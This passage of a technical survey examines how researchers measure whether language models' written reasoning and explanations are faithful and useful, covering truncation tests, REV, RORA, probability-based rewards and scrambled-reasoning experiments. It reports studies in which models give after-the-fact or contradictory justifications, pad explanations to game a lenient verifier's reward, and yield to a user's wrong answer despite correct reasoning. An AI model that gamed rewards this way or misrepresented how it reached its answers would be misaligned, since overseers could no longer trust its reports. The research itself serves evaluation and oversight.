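When the answer did not change, the model had either noticed the error or ignored it, and it is hard to tell which. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort these cases. Depending on the instructions they gave it, the share classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%.

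### Text that is unneeded and text that is false

If cutting or altering the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the model did not need that text to reach the answer, but the text may still accurately describe how the model got there. Suppose a model immediately answers that sound cannot travel through space, then writes that sound needs matter and that space is nearly empty. The network may have used those facts before writing anything. In that case, deleting the sentences would not change the answer, but they would still be a faithful account. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and it occurred in the experiments of Lewis-Lim and colleagues, where some reasoning credited a planted cue but had little effect on the answer.

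Treating the two as the same can turn a score upside down. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined a common score that removes each of $T$ steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer $a$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big|\,p(a \mid \text{all steps}) - p(a \mid \text{all steps except } i)\Big|$$

Angdembay and colleagues compared the score with human labels for 633 pieces of reasoning from two small models. The score rated a random faithful piece above a random unfaithful one only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Among correct answers, faithful reasoning scored 0.230 on average and after-the-fact justification scored 0.405. They suggest that a model that has solved a problem itself can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model justifying a borrowed answer cannot.

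Human labels are a doubtful standard here because annotators cannot see how the network reached its answer. But the same reversal appeared in a set whose labels came from an experiment in which the researchers had planted hints and knew which answers depended on them.

Showing that reasoning is false requires a different kind of evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of questions with opposite answers. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it mostly answered no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable by itself, but no single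 line of reasoning produces both answers.

Over 4,834 such pairs, the share with this kind of systematic contradiction ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that the two wordings might lead a model to recall different facts. They think it more likely that the models lean towards yes or no for certain types of question and then argue for that answer, because they found traces of the leaning inside a network before the reasoning began. Truncation could easily miss this problem. If the dubious argument about continents tips the model towards no, removing it will change the answer, and the test will count that as evidence of faithfulness.

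## How far an explanation raises the probability of the correct answer

An explanation can influence a model without being useful, so researchers also measure how far it raises the probability of the correct answer $y^*$, whatever the model first predicted. With $x$ for the input and $z$ for the explanation, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \log p(y^* \mid x, z) - \log p(y^* \mid x)$$

Some studies leave out the logarithm, and some report only the first term. These probabilities often come from a different model than the one that wrote the explanation.

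Fidelity scores follow the class the model predicted, so they can give the opposite verdict when the model is wrong. The toy classifier calls "Spielberg directs, and the ending is dreadful" positive with a probability of 0.86, although the correct class is negative. Two possible rationales score as follows:

| Rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Probability of the correct class from the rationale alone |
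|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| "the ending is dreadful" | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

An empty input would give the correct class a probability of 0.50. "Spielberg" explains the model's mistake well but lowers the probability of the correct class, while "the ending is dreadful" raises it, even though that phrase counted against the model's prediction. With written explanations, researchers usually keep the whole input and add the explanation to it.

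### Label leakage

An explanation can raise the probability of the correct answer without containing any reason for it, a problem called label leakage. For example, if the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse and the explanation is "The answer is True," any model given this explanation will assign the correct answer a probability close to 1. Label leakage also occurs in milder forms, such as when an explanation paraphrases the answer in the middle of a real argument.

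Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, try to credit only what an explanation adds to a bare restatement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the restatement $b$ is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one evaluator model, $g'$, to produce the answer from the restatement, and another, $g$, to produce it from the restatement and the explanation together:

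$$\text{REV} = \log g(y \mid z, b) - \log g'(y \mid b)$$

If $g'$ gives "refrigerator" 0.50 and $g$ gives it 0.90, the score is 0.59. An explanation that only repeats the restatement scores about 0. Human-written explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA but only 0.08 on e-SNLI, because most e-SNLI explanations follow a template such as "A implies B".

REV can also be used to score how well a model's reasoning supports the answer it chose, even if that answer is wrong. On common-sense questions, GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA, a language model from Google, 59%, but their reasoning had average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99. Both models mostly wrote reasoning that supported whatever answer they then gave.

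REV's weak point is that the restatement contains the answer. On true-or-false questions it can give the answer away almost completely, which leaves a good explanation with nothing to add. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, therefore drop the restatement and train the evaluator to ignore leaks, in three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The words it relies on count as leaks, since so simple a model is unlikely to have followed an argument.
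2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, which produces versions of the explanation that leak "true" and versions that leak "false".
3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to use only what predicts the correct answer equally well in each.

The score is the average gain over $n$ questions, where $p_\Phi$ comes from this evaluator and $p_\Theta$ from one that never sees an explanation:

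$$\text{RORA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p_\Phi(y_i^* \mid x_i, z_i) - \log p_\Theta(y_i^* \mid x_i)\Big]$$

Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions for which people had supplied the relevant facts:

| Explanation | Gain without correction | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied by people | 0.121 | -0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
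| Question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.505 | -0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

If the evaluator starts at a probability of 0.50, an uncorrected gain of 0.673 takes it to 0.98, because $0.50 \times e^{0.673} = 0.98$. A gain of 0.115 takes it to 0.56. RORA is the only one of the three scores that ranks the facts above the bare answer, and adding the answer to the facts hardly changes it. (Leakage-adjusted simulatability, an older score, is undefined when every explanation leaks.)

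RORA's values still depend on the evaluator. The facts supplied by people scored 0.115 with a weaker evaluator and 0.381 with a stronger one. Explanations by GPT-4 scored 0.283 with the weaker evaluator, well above the human-supplied facts, probably because those facts are listed without the steps that connect them to the answer. For individual explanations, RORA had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is a clear improvement, but the correlation is still too weak for judging a single explanation.

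There is also no sharp line between a leak and a reason. "People can ride horses" comes close to stating the answer, but it is the central premise of the argument. RORA may discount a good reason if a small model can learn to associate its wording with one answer.

Researchers may penalize or reward a rise in the correct answer's probability, depending on whether the model that wrote the text was rewriting the question or solving it. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that a second model answers them better. It deducts reward when the rewriting makes the correct answer too predictable to a judge model, because a large rise suggests that the rewriter included the answer in the question. Researchers can reward the same rise when a model has to solve the question itself without seeing the correct answer.

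### Rewarding a model for making the correct answer probable

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a reward scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the final answer. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, wanted a reward for subjects where no such program exists. They let the model write its reasoning and answer, replace its answer with the reference answer, and average the probabilities that the model gives to the reference answer's tokens:

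$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} p(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

The reward uses the average of the token probabilities because multiplying them makes it too sensitive to a single token. If the tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063. Raising the first probability to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but only raises the average from 0.54 to 0.55.

RLPR also computes the reference answer's average probability without the reasoning and subtracts it from the average with the reasoning. If the average is 0.40 without the reasoning and 0.55 with it, the reward is 0.15. Without this subtraction, easy questions would earn a high reward whatever the model wrote. Training with RLPR raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%, slightly more than the 52.6% from training with rule-based answer checks.

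Rewards that use the probability of the whole answer work poorly for long answers. If an answer has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.90, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.0000000007. Better reasoning that raised each token's probability to 0.91 would make the answer nine times as likely, but the reward would still be practically zero, so the model would learn almost nothing. The logarithm of the probability would rise from -21.1 to -18.9, a difference large enough to learn from.

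*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compares such rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, using two sets of mathematics problems with short answers and two datasets with long answers. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 on MATH, which has short answers, and on a collection of proofs. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the reference answer, so lower is better.

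| Reward | Correct on MATH | Perplexity on MATH | Perplexity on proofs | Tokens of reasoning on proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.1% | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Right or wrong | 42.7% | 13.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Probability of the answer | 44.2% | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 3.0 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 43.3% | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |

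Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability was the only option that performed well in all their settings. As expected, the model learned nothing about proofs from the plain probability of the answer. But their conclusion seems a little strong, because the mean token probability that RLPR uses was nearly as good on proofs. On MATH, when the models sampled tokens at random from their probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable one, the model trained on log-probability got 34.7% of answers right, against 41.4% for the model trained on plain probability.

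On proofs, log-probability training cut the reasoning from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting. The resulting perplexity of 3.04 matched that of a model trained to answer without reasoning. The reward therefore worked on long answers, but it did so by removing the explanation.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely reason for the initial shortening. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability of the correct answer, so the reward favoured shorter reasoning. On MATH the reasoning later returned to its earlier length, but on proofs it never did. Penalising short reasoning kept it longer but made performance worse.

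Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* that as reasoning gets longer, the reference answer's probability often settles into a narrow range. When that probability is the reward, different attempts earn nearly the same reward, and training becomes unstable and inefficient.

A single reward for the whole attempt also fails to distinguish good steps from bad ones. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) starts from the log-probability of the correct answer and adjusts the credit for each token of the reasoning. A token gets more credit if the model gives it a higher probability when the prompt includes the correct answer. This raised average accuracy on mathematics and science to 34.0%, from 31.5% with the log-probability alone.

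The adjustment favours whatever the model would write if it already knew the answer, which could encourage leakage. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some grounds for concern. Models trained on reasoning written with the answer in view stated the correct answer within the first fifth of their own reasoning 48.7% of the time, against 36.5% for models trained on reasoning written without it. They were also less accurate. Piao and Park's method improved accuracy, but that does not show whether the model reasons towards the answer or backwards from it.

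### Correct answers with uninformative reasoning

Rewarding the probability of the reference answer is, on average, the same as sampling an answer and rewarding an exact match, so findings on right-or-wrong rewards are relevant to probability rewards too. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tracked two properties of the reasoning during training with right-or-wrong rewards.

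Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is a version of the truncation test. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens. CIR averages the distance between $p_k$ and the probability after the full reasoning:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k,\, p_T\big)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. CIR is 0 if the answer's probability stays the same from before the reasoning to the end of it.

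Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether an outside reader can recover an answer from the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues delete any explicit statement of the answer and ask GPT-4o-mini to answer twice, once from the question and the reasoning and once from the reasoning alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. They acknowledge that this standard is lenient, because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

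Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 3B were trained on tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems whose answers can be checked automatically. For Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell on 19 of 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On one task about transforming a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids.

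This is probably because the model did not need to reason on these tasks. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model did about 5 percentage points better when the researchers trained it to answer directly than when they trained it with reasoning. On the other tasks, training with reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points. CIR and SR both increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

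Two remedies raised both CIR and SR. One was to train the model first on a few reasoning examples from a stronger model, o3-mini. On eight tasks with very low scores, 64 examples raised final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65, and accuracy also improved. The other was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which left accuracy about the same. A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question.

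Rewarding CIR may nevertheless make reasoning less useful. *CRoS* (2026) argues that a model can raise such a score by putting less useful information into its reasoning, because its answer then depends more on guessing and is more likely to change when the reasoning is cut short. With two truncation-based rewards, one of them CIR, only 27% and 30% of the reasoning explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% for the paper's own method. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues saw more concrete steps after adding CIR, so the effect probably depends on the tasks and the training procedure.

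Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, could check explanations against an exact answer key. Their model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action. Ten features, such as the user's role, describe each case, and a program can compute every smallest set of features that settles the decision. A reward for the correct decision alone could not be used to separate good explanations from bad ones. The worse of two explanations received the higher reward 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half.

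Rewarding the model for naming features that suffice for the decision taught it to name too many, typically seven or eight where three could be enough. Its average reward reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised that score to 0.871, so the model was capable of better explanations. However, the answer key contains the true reasons under the rules, and a model could name those correctly without having used them.

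### How short an explanation can be

Padding and vague plans both suggest asking how much text an explanation needs. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, treat the explanation $Z$ as a compressed version of the input $X$ that should keep whatever helps to predict the correct answer $Y$:

$$\max_Z \; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

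$I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to penalise extra detail. Neither term is practical to compute for a large language model, so they use the probability of the correct answer for the first and the length of the explanation for the second. They call this probability "sufficiency", although it is measured for the correct answer rather than the model's prediction.

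Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.1, explained their answers to 2,590 school science questions in English and in Persian translation. They then shortened each explanation by 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, answered the questions using these explanations. In English, its accuracy was 71.2% without an explanation and between 85.0% and 90.7% with a full one. With explanations shortened by 90%, its accuracy stayed above 84% when GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek V3.1 had written them, but fell below 75% when Llama 4 Scout or Mistral Small 3.1 had. As the explanations got shorter, accuracy fell faster in Persian than in English.

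Answer leakage could account for part of the effect that remains after explanations are shortened. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak masked option letters and exact copies of the options, but not paraphrases, so an explanation cut to a single sentence may be mostly a reworded answer without the reason for it.

The reported probabilities also look doubtful. In Persian without explanations, the small model was right 47.9% of the time and supposedly gave the correct option an average probability of 72.8%. When the model is wrong, the correct option must have a probability below 50%, so the average could not exceed 73.9% even if the model were certain every time it was right. The 72.8% may instead be the average probability of the model's own top choice. If so, the model was less confident in its top choice with Cohere Command R's explanations (66.1%) but right more often (69.2%), and these results are compatible.

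*TRiMS* (2026) uses the length of the shortest correct reasoning a model produces for a question as a lower limit on the length of compressed reasoning. It consistently found such a limit in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The limit depends on the model and the prompt, so reasoning that is long enough for one model may be too short for another model or for a person.

### A rise in probability as evidence of faithfulness

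If a model's own reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, and the model then gives that answer, the text had some influence on the answer. That is evidence of causal faithfulness, but it does not show that the model followed the argument in the text. Barez and colleagues describe competition mathematics problems on which models made nonsensical leaps in their reasoning and still reached the correct answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) separates whether reasoning helped a model reach the correct answer from whether the reasoning validly derives that answer.

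A model may not give an answer even if that answer has a high probability after the reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions on which a user pushes a wrong option. Sometimes the reasoning reached the correct option but the model gave a wrong one. In these cases, the correct option still had an average probability of 0.82 immediately after the reasoning. The reasoning would score very well as support for the correct answer, but it doesn't explain why the model gave in to the user.

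When a separate evaluator supplies the probabilities, as in REV and RORA, a rise is not evidence of faithfulness, because the measurement does not involve the model that wrote the explanation. When a model is wrong, a faithful explanation will often lower the probability of the correct answer, as "Spielberg" did. A developer who keeps only the explanations that raise that probability will tend to discard the ones that reveal the model's errors.

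## Why insufficient or unfaithful explanations can still raise accuracy

The toy classifier called a bad review positive because of the word "Spielberg". The phrase "the ending is dreadful" explained that mistake poorly, but it made the correct class more likely. One might expect such cases to be rare, on the following reasoning:

1. A good explanation contains what led the model to its prediction, so the model should make the same prediction from the explanation alone.
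2. Sufficiency measures how well the explanation preserves the prediction.
3. An explanation with low sufficiency is therefore a poor one.
4. A poor explanation is useless, so it cannot help a model give more correct answers.

Many written explanations can be good without being enough to preserve the prediction by themselves. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) argues that it is fair to require sufficiency when some of the input's words are enough to predict the label, but not when the task requires reasoning. For example, "People can ride horses" is a good reason to think that Chuck Norris could ride a horse, but it doesn't tell a model what the question is. On one set of common-sense questions, models were 5–12% more accurate with the question and the explanation than with the explanation alone. The difference was only 1% on e-SNLI, whose annotators had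 to write self-contained explanations.

Sufficiency also follows a probability, which can fall a long way without changing the answer. And preserving an answer is only useful if the answer is right. Here are three invented predictions in a task with two classes:

| Answer from the full text | Its probability, full text | Its probability, rationale alone | Sufficiency | Answer from the rationale alone |
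|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.83 | Right |
| Right | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.61 | Right |
| Right | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.96 | Wrong |

In the top row, the probability of the wrong class falls by 0.17, so sufficiency is only 0.83, but the correct class now has a probability of 0.62 and the model gets the answer right. In the middle row, sufficiency is much lower and accuracy does not change. Only the rationale with the highest sufficiency lowers accuracy.

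With two classes, a rationale with a sufficiency of 1 can never correct an error, because the model gives the predicted class at least as much probability from the rationale alone as from the full input. So accuracy can rise only if some rationales are insufficient. Normalising the score does not help. If an empty input gives the wrong class in the top row a probability of 0.50, that row's rationale has a normalised sufficiency of 0, the lowest possible value.

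A low score can still be evidence that a rationale is unfaithful, but not that it is useless. An explanation can also raise accuracy by removing distracting text, supplying useful words, changing the format or amount of computation, or leaking the correct label.

### Accuracy with the rationale alone

Carton and colleagues tested how human rationales affect accuracy by training and testing RoBERTa in three ways:

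| Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|
| Full texts | Full texts |
| Full texts | Rationales only |
| Rationales only | Rationales only |

Training on rationales lets the model adapt to fragments. Carton and colleagues expected the model trained and tested on full texts to be the most accurate, because it had all the information and its test texts resembled its training texts. But on four of the six datasets, at least one of the other two arrangements was more accurate.

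On MultiRC, the reading-comprehension questions, average sufficiency was 0.85, and accuracy rose when the model trained on full texts received only the rationales. Accuracy fell on SST, the short film-review snippets, where sufficiency was almost the same, and on E-SNLI, where it was 0.77. Normalised sufficiency did not predict these changes either, since it was lower for MultiRC's rationales than for SST's.

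The same average sufficiency can accompany either a rise or a fall in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 true-or-false questions with complete certainty, and 15 of its answers flip, again with complete certainty, when it is given only the rationales. Average sufficiency is 0.85. Accuracy rises by 5 percentage points if 10 of those 15 original answers were wrong, and falls by 5 points if only 5 were. Carton and colleagues therefore warn against using fidelity based on output probability "as the sole arbiter of explanation quality".

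Rationales plausibly raise accuracy by removing distracting text. Human rationales did best by accuracy on Movie, MultiRC and FEVER, which have by far the longest texts. A model that receives only the marked quarter of a passage has much less irrelevant material to mislead it, whereas SST's snippets are so short that there is little to remove. RoBERTa can normally process only 512 tokens at a time, so on full film reviews a rationale may also include evidence that the model would otherwise never receive. With only six datasets, however, the pattern could be due to some difference between the tasks other than text length.

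Training on rationales improved accuracy on rationales in four of the six datasets, most clearly on E-SNLI. Some of the earlier loss on E-SNLI therefore probably came from the model being unfamiliar with text fragments rather than from missing evidence. In three of these four datasets, the model trained on rationales was also more accurate than the model that had the full texts.

### The influence of the surrounding text

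A low sufficiency score may reflect the words outside the rationale more than those inside it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives the example of a film review whose rationale is "the greatest family-oriented". The model gave "positive" a higher probability for these words alone than for the whole review, so the other words had lowered that probability. Kamp and colleagues call the fall in probability from the full text to the rationale "contextual impact", which is high when sufficiency is low.

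One study trained four small networks to detect arguments, hate speech, sentiment and other properties of texts. It also trained a second version of each network with a penalty for attention weights that differed from human rationales. If sufficiency measured how informative a rationale is, the networks should have done best on texts with highly sufficient rationales.

Models trained with rationales tended to do worse on texts with high sufficiency. In one task, BERT had to detect arguments on topics absent from its training data. When trained with rationales, its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the lowest sufficiency than on the tenth with the highest. On the tasks where training with rationales had helped the other models most, the gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues conclude that low sufficiency reflects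 the impact of the context, not a weak rationale.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. In the example, the measure tracks the probability of the correct class. That probability can fall by 0.80 only if it was at least 0.80 on the full text, so the original network was right. It can rise by 0.80 only if it started at 0.20 or less, so a network with two classes was wrong. Texts with very low sufficiency therefore tend to be ones the network classifies correctly, whatever the quality of their rationales. This weakens the evidence about context, but it is also another reason not to treat low sufficiency as a sign of a useless rationale.

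A dataset's average sufficiency also had no significant correlation with how much training with rationales helped, although six datasets are too few to rule out a correlation. Each network improved on only six to eight of 14 task versions. BERT's score for detecting arguments rose by 14% on new topics and by 1% on familiar ones.

Sufficiency and usefulness did go together in one comparison. For the hate-speech dataset, Kamp and colleagues built one set of rationales from every word that any annotator had marked and another from only the words that all annotators had marked. The first set had higher sufficiency and mostly led to better training results. But its rationales were longer and left out less of the text, so its higher sufficiency is unsurprising.

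### Useful words in scrambled reasoning

Researchers can also add an explanation to the full question, which supplies words the question lacks. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) tested how much the benefit depends on those words forming an argument. One model wrote its reasoning for each question. Wang and Wei then scrambled the text, inserted it into a second model's context as if that model had written it, and asked the second model for the answer. They used eight pairings of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, some of which paired a model with itself.

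Suppose the reasoning is "There were 12 eggs and 5 broke, so 7 eggs are left." Wang and Wei could shuffle all the words, or they could cut the text into blocks of three words and shuffle the blocks, which might give "eggs and 5 eggs are left. There were 12 broke, so 7". One pairing produced these results on 1,500 difficult multiple-choice questions:

| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
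| All words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Intact | 84.2% |

Explanations with their words in random order still produced 57% of the improvement. Keeping three-word blocks intact raised this to 83%, while sentence order accounted for less than one percentage point. Most of the scrambled versions would be worthless to a reader as explanations.

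Wang and Wei checked several simpler reasons for the gain:

- **Copying the stated answer.** They deleted every sentence that declared the answer, which removed about 3–11% of the words. Accuracy hardly changed. On the logic questions it fell by about half a percentage point, and on the other two sets the difference was not statistically significant.
- **A conclusion at the end.** They cut more and more text from the end of the reasoning. Accuracy declined steadily, with no sudden drop that would suggest a single decisive passage.
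- **Words from the correct option.** They replaced these with words from a wrong option. Accuracy fell, but the model chose that wrong option only about 6–8% of the time.
- **Any text on the topic.** They supplied Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic, which gave almost no improvement.
- **General tolerance of scrambled text.** They shuffled the questions instead of the reasoning. The model then needed much longer blocks to recover its accuracy.

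These controls are good evidence that the reasoning supplies specific, useful combinations of words. Wang and Wei also copied the network's internal values from a run with three-word blocks into a run with shuffled words. Doing this in layers 4 to 12 restored most of the difference between the runs in how strongly the model favoured the correct answer. They propose that short combinations of words activate relevant information early in the network, without the model having to follow the whole argument.

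Short combinations of words were less useful for hard mathematics problems without answer options. With the same pairing, accuracy was 11.8% without reasoning, 36.8% with shuffled words, 57.3% with three-word blocks and 72.3% with intact reasoning. Shuffled words thus gave 41% of the improvement that intact reasoning gave, compared with 57% on the multiple-choice questions. This is probably because an equation such as "12 - 5 = 7" means little when its numbers and symbols are separated.

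In the experiment, the second model is given reasoning that another run of a model has already completed. The order of the steps may have mattered a good deal when the first model wrote them, since each could build on the one before, but the second model can use the results in any order.

### Invalid steps and filler

Earlier experiments had tested the validity of reasoning separately from its format. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) changed the reasoning in a prompt's worked examples. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

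A version of GPT-3 solved 15.4% of a sample of school mathematics problems when the examples in its prompt contained no reasoning, 48.5% when they contained valid reasoning and 39.5% when they contained invalid reasoning. The abstract describes this as preserving over 80–90% of performance on various measures, but the 39.5% includes problems the model could solve without reasoning in the examples. Invalid reasoning preserved 73% of the improvement that valid reasoning produced over the 15.4% baseline.

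When the model's answer was right, its own reasoning was almost always valid, so it had not copied the faulty logic in the examples. The examples seem to have indicated what sort of solution to write, and the model could already write one. This experiment is therefore not evidence that a model can reach correct answers through invalid reasoning of its own.

Format alone was not enough, though. When the examples contained reasoning with unrelated numbers and wording, accuracy was 11.0%, lower than with no reasoning. Putting the parts of the reasoning in the wrong order reduced accuracy to 23.1%. This is a much bigger effect than Wang and Wei found from shuffling sentences, probably because a model that imitates disordered examples has to find the solution while writing in a bad order, whereas Wang and Wei's second model received a finished solution.

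Critics had objected that such experiments used only a few easy tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison of valid and invalid examples on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen for their difficulty, and again found that both raised accuracy by similar amounts. It also found that some supposedly valid examples in earlier work contained logical errors.

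Reasoning might also help just because each extra token, whatever it is, lets the network do more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning the model had written for the question. If the dots had produced the same gain as the reasoning, the computation responsible for the gain could have been missing from the written reasoning.

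Early results suggested that language models could not benefit from such filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) then showed that small networks could learn to, though only with special training. On certain artificial tasks, they reached perfect accuracy with dots and only low accuracy when they had to answer immediately. The benefit is also limited in theory, because filler lets a network do more calculations in parallel but does not let it write down one result and build on it, as real reasoning does.

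More recent models benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes experiments by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require combining three facts. In the paper's own tests, accuracy rose with the amount of filler, then levelled off and eventually declined. Counting does not explain how the model combined the facts, so researchers who want to credit an accuracy gain to the content of an explanation need to compare the explanation with filler of the same length.

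### Choosing faithful explanations for a prompt

If faithfulness made explanations useful, a prompt with the most faithful examples should work best. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The six benchmarks covered common sense, entailment, sarcasm, causal judgement, true-or-false logic and school mathematics. Each prompt contained six solved examples drawn from questions the model had originally got wrong.

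They scored the model's own explanations for faithfulness in two ways. One score averages three tests, such as whether the model recognises that it lacks information once the explanation's key words are gone. The other has the model edit its explanation to support a different answer, and checks whether it then gives that answer. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with randomly chosen self-explanations, on a scale where 1 means every answer is right:

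| Explanations chosen | All six benchmarks | School mathematics (GSM8K) | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most faithful, combined score | +0.010 | +0.073 | -0.003 |
| Most faithful, editing score | +0.009 | -0.003 | +0.011 |
| Least faithful, combined score | -0.035 | -0.048 | -0.032 |
| Least faithful, editing score | -0.041 | -0.383 | +0.028 |

On average, the most faithful explanations helped slightly and the least faithful did some harm, but these averages depend heavily on a few results. Without GSM8K, the explanations that were least faithful by the editing score gave the best accuracy, raising it by 0.109 on sarcasm and 0.046 on common sense. On GSM8K, they lowered the accuracy of all four models by between 0.280 and 0.526. The gain of 0.073 from the most faithful explanations is less reliable because it came almost entirely from Llama 3.3 70B, which improved by 0.350.

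Choosing different explanations also meant choosing different example questions. Dhaini and colleagues ran the same questions without explanations on the five benchmarks other than GSM8K, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Example questions | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.679 | 0.709 |
| Chosen for faithfulness, combined score | 0.702 | 0.706 |
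| Chosen for faithfulness, editing score | 0.700 | 0.720 |

The questions selected for the faithfulness of their explanations were better examples even without those explanations. Including explanations added 0.030 to accuracy when the questions were random, but only 0.004 or 0.020 when they were selected for faithfulness. There is no such comparison for the least faithful explanations, so their effects could also come partly from the questions.

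The scores also probably did not measure faithfulness in the usual sense. The explanations argued for correct answers that the model had not originally given, so they were unlikely to describe how it reached its first answer. A high score more likely means that the model's answer tends to follow the explanation. The two scores also conflicted for about half of the explanations.

The gap between faithfulness and usefulness is clearer when another model writes the explanations. GPT-4o-mini's explanations of the correct answers were not written to describe how Mistral 7B or the Llama models work, but with randomly chosen examples they helped these models more than the models' own explanations did. Average accuracy was 0.770 with GPT-4o-mini's explanations, 0.706 with the models' own and 0.686 with none. On sarcasm, explanations by the reasoning model o3-mini raised accuracy from 0.587 to 0.814,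 while self-explanations lowered it to 0.556.

The explanations did have to fit their questions. Dhaini and colleagues swapped explanations among the examples rated most faithful by the combined score. Average accuracy fell by 0.038 with self-explanations and by 0.102 with explanations from GPT-4o-mini. Explanations from a different benchmark lowered it by 0.075.

Mismatched explanations can still help. On the true-or-false logic problems, self-explanations raised accuracy from 0.732 to 0.869, and accuracy was still about 0.77 after the swap. The remaining gain may come from format, as with the invalid chocolate example, since the explanations show how to work through a logical expression step by step.

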